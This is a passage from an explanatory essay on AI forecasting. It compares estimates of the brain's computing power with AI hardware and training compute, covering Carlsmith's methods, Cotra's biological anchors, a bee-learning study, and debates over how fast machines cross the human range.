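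The limit method uses physics to set a maximum on how much computation the brain can do. Landauer's principle gives the least energy needed to erase one bit, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do no more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith found this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

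He gave little weight to the communication method, which compares how much information brains and computers move around, and he had not checked the existing estimates based on it.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. The mechanistic range alone spans a factor of 10,000. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the top of that range becomes affordable about 27 years after the bottom.

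Much of the disagreement is about how much computation a single neuron does. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that popular estimates were far too low because they counted only spikes and synapses. He pointed to dendritic spikes, which are electrical bursts in a neuron's branches, and likened one neuron to an image-recognition network. He concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. Beniaguev and colleagues built a network that imitates a cortical neuron, and Carlsmith calculated that it needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain of 100 billion neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is also a high estimate.

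Modeling a neuron's branches separately need not take much more computation. In Carlsmith's example, a simple model neuron adds 1,000 inputs and then applies one threshold-like operation equivalent to ten additions, for a total of 1,010 operations. In a more realistic neuron, each of ten branches adds 100 inputs and applies its own threshold, and the cell body then combines the results, for a total of 1,120 operations, or 11% more. The increase is this small only if the model already updates every input at every time step. If it otherwise computes only when a spike arrives, recalculating all the branches at every step could take a hundred times as much computation.

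Counting low-level parts can also give far too high an estimate. A V100, a chip widely used for AI in 2020, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times fewer. Dettmers' conclusion has a similar weakness, because a machine may reach the same result as the neurons with less computation.

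The Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, which is above the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. It had no human abilities because nobody had the software to give it any. Carlsmith had warned that computing power is not enough without the right software, and that a machine also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. He cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses and had to regenerate them at every step.

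### Cotra and the cost of training

Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* explains that people can program a computer with exact instructions or train it by trial and error. Training takes much more computation than running the finished system. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image classifier uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

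In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used this cost to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the industrial revolution. The brain is evidence that some amount of training is enough, but, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains, it is unclear what should count as the brain's training. Cotra therefore used six "biological anchors".

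The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does while growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the total is

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

The evolution anchor counts all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. If 10^21 small animals were alive at any time, averaging 10^4 FLOP/s each, a billion years of evolution comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The two ways of counting the brain's training therefore differ by a factor of more than 10^17.

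The other anchors fall between these extremes. One takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome. Three assume a network that uses about as much computing power as a brain, then apply empirical rules for how much training a network of a given size needs. These three differ in how long the system must act before it receives feedback on its performance.

Cotra adjusted the lifetime total upward. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, her median for that anchor was about 10^28 operations, and she gave it a weight of only 5%. One reason to adjust upward is that things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

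Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, assuming about six operations per active parameter per token, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. That is three times the human lifetime total. The resulting system was trained on far more text than any adult has read, but it cannot do much of what an adult can. A training run that uses as much computation as a human lifetime is evidently enough to produce a useful system, but not one with the full range of human abilities.

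Cotra's overall median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her disputed assumptions held up, including her confidence in larger networks, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

The forecast date depends heavily on assumptions unrelated to brains. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the required computation every 3.5 years. At that rate, developers in 2026 would need about 30% of the 2020 amount. If the requirement halved every year, they would need less than 2%. An error in this rate can matter as much as a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

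### Bees against image classifiers

*How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, a study from an Open Philanthropy internship, tested whether computing power is a good guide to ability. If it is, a program that uses as much computing power as a bee's brain should do about as well as a bee. The study compared bees and programs at learning to classify pictures from a few examples, and found that a trained network could match bees with roughly a thousandth of the computation.

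Applying that factor to Cotra's model, with nothing else changed, would have moved her median from 2050 to 2035. The study advised a much smaller change because the figures were so uncertain.

The main objection is that the network does only this one task. A bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement, and its brain has to control flight, navigate and find food. If a bee uses a thousandth of its brain to tell the pictures apart, the bee and the network are equally efficient. Nobody knows the real share, but models with a handful of neurons can do some of the tasks used to test bees. The study therefore shows that a machine can match one of an animal's skills with little computation, but not that it can match the animal's full range of skills.

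### One machine at several places on the ladder

Dividing Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s by a round 10^14 synapses gives 10 FLOP/s per synapse for a person. The table applies the same rate to other animals, using assumed synapse numbers for the bee and the mouse. For the V100, one byte of memory counts as one synapse, as in Moravec's work. For Kimi K2, one parameter counts as one synapse, and the table assumes two operations per active parameter for each token produced.

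| | FLOP/s | Synapses or their equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^7 |
| Honeybee | 10^10 | 10^9 |
| Mouse | 10^13 | 10^12 |
| Person | 10^15 | 10^14 |
| V100 chip with 32 gigabytes of memory | 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^10 |
| Kimi K2 writing 10 tokens a second | 6.4 × 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Kimi K2 writing 1,000 tokens a second | 6.4 × 10^13 | 10^12 |

The V100 performs ten times as many FLOP/s as a mouse brain and a tenth as many as a human brain, but its memory corresponds to only about a thirtieth of a mouse's synapses. Moravec thought that computers and brains both had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so either measure would give the same ranking. The V100 has about 1/3,000 of the memory it would need to fit that rule.

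Kimi K2, by contrast, is well below a mouse by FLOP/s when it runs at 10 tokens a second, but level with one by synapses. Running it on faster hardware at 1,000 tokens a second would put it above the mouse by FLOP/s, but its answers would be the same. FLOP/s therefore mixes what a system can do with how quickly it does it. Neither column would let us predict that Kimi K2, unlike a mouse, can write a computer program but cannot move through a physical environment.

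### Wilczek's forecast after seven years

Wilczek reached the opposite kind of conclusion in 2019, arguing that machines would not overtake people for decades or centuries because they had too few connections. By 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra had scored higher than the human figure in mathematics with diagrams and in understanding medical images.

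Developers achieved this without giving transistors anything like a neuron's thousands of connections. This is strong evidence against the claim that sparse physical wiring keeps machines from matching people at demanding intellectual work. Growth in the number of links inside artificial networks may have produced some of the gains, as a defender of Wilczek could argue, but those links are numbers stored in memory. Wilczek's argument was about the physical hardware, which proved able to support them.

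The results do not refute his date. He was forecasting when machines would outstrip human intelligence, and current systems still do worse than people at counting objects, storing lasting memories and many physical tasks. Because he said "decades" in 2019, his forecast would clearly fail only if machines overtook people in all areas before about 2039. The results also do not show that dense wiring is useless. It may be part of the reason people learn so much from so little experience.

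Wilczek also predicted a long period of coexistence, with people growing closer to their devices until the young were "cyborgs from the very beginning". People and AI systems now work together, though seven years is too short to test whether this will last.

### Whether the human range is narrow

Yudkowsky argued that machines will cross the human range of intelligence quickly, even if nobody can say when they will reach it. He drew a scale that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to a "village idiot" and Einstein. He put the last two almost on top of each other, not far apart as people usually imagine them, because all human brains share nearly the same design and differ much more from a mouse's. A machine that improves steadily from the mouse's level would then pass the whole human range almost at once.

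Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this reasoning. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because of a broken part. The slow cars have almost the same design as the fast ones, and a mechanic could fix them in an afternoon. But an inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour may be two centuries away from a rocket car, because nearly all the design work that went into the slow rocket cars is still to be done. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet machines passed the level of the dead long ago and did not then quickly surpass the living.

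She suggests that harmful mutations may cause much of the variation in human intelligence. Selection removes these mutations while new ones appear, so people would vary in intelligence whether minds were easy or hard to improve by design. The variation would then be very weak evidence of how hard the task is. Her objection defeats the inference from similar brains to fast progress, but progress could still be fast for other reasons. Developers can often improve a network by training a larger version of the same design, which takes much less invention than going from a cart to a rocket.

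The history of particular tasks is more direct evidence.

| Task | Amateur level | Best human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1959: Arthur Samuel's program plays better than Samuel | 1994: Chinook wins the world title | 35 years |
| Chess | 1967: Mac Hack plays in human tournaments | 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 30 years |
| Go | about 1970: Albert Zobrist's program beats beginners | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | about 46 years |
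| Labelling photographs | 2013: 11.7% errors, against 12% for a person with little practice | 2015: 3.6% errors, against 5.1% for a practised person | about 2 years |

In the three board games, machines took decades to cross the human range, which the argument implies they should cross very quickly. Photograph labelling fits the argument better, though two people are too few to measure the human range well. The start dates are also rough, since "amateur" covers a wide range of skill.

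Slow hardware explains some of the delay. Moravec recalled that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second from the 1970s until about 1990. Once the method and the hardware existed, a single program could improve very quickly. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and, after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Machines therefore took about 46 years to cross the human range in Go if one counts the research, or three days if one counts only the training. Forecasts of sudden progress often rely on the training time, which applies only after somebody has found a method that works.

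### What an estimator can still use

A network's size is a rough guide to how much it can store, because it can hold only a few bits per parameter, whatever its speed. A small system that can't look up information therefore lacks the storage for some abilities. A large system may still lack a particular ability if its parameters hold the wrong information.

A model's speed indicates how much it can produce in a day. At 1,000 tokens a second, a model produces about 69 million words in 24 hours, some 1,200 times as many as a fast typist produces in an eight-hour day. Estimating how much of that is useful work requires knowing how often the output is right and how long it takes to check. If a person must spend a minute checking every page, the checking soon limits the useful output, and running the model faster doesn't increase it.

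For everything else, direct tests are a better guide than comparisons with animals, and forecasters have begun to use them instead. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will be so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Its model still estimates how much computation such a system will need, but bases the estimate on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. The forecast can be wrong if the trend in those measurements changes, or if success on test tasks does not carry over to real projects. But unlike a comparison with a mouse, it starts from what AI systems have done, and forecasters can correct it each time METR tests a new model.
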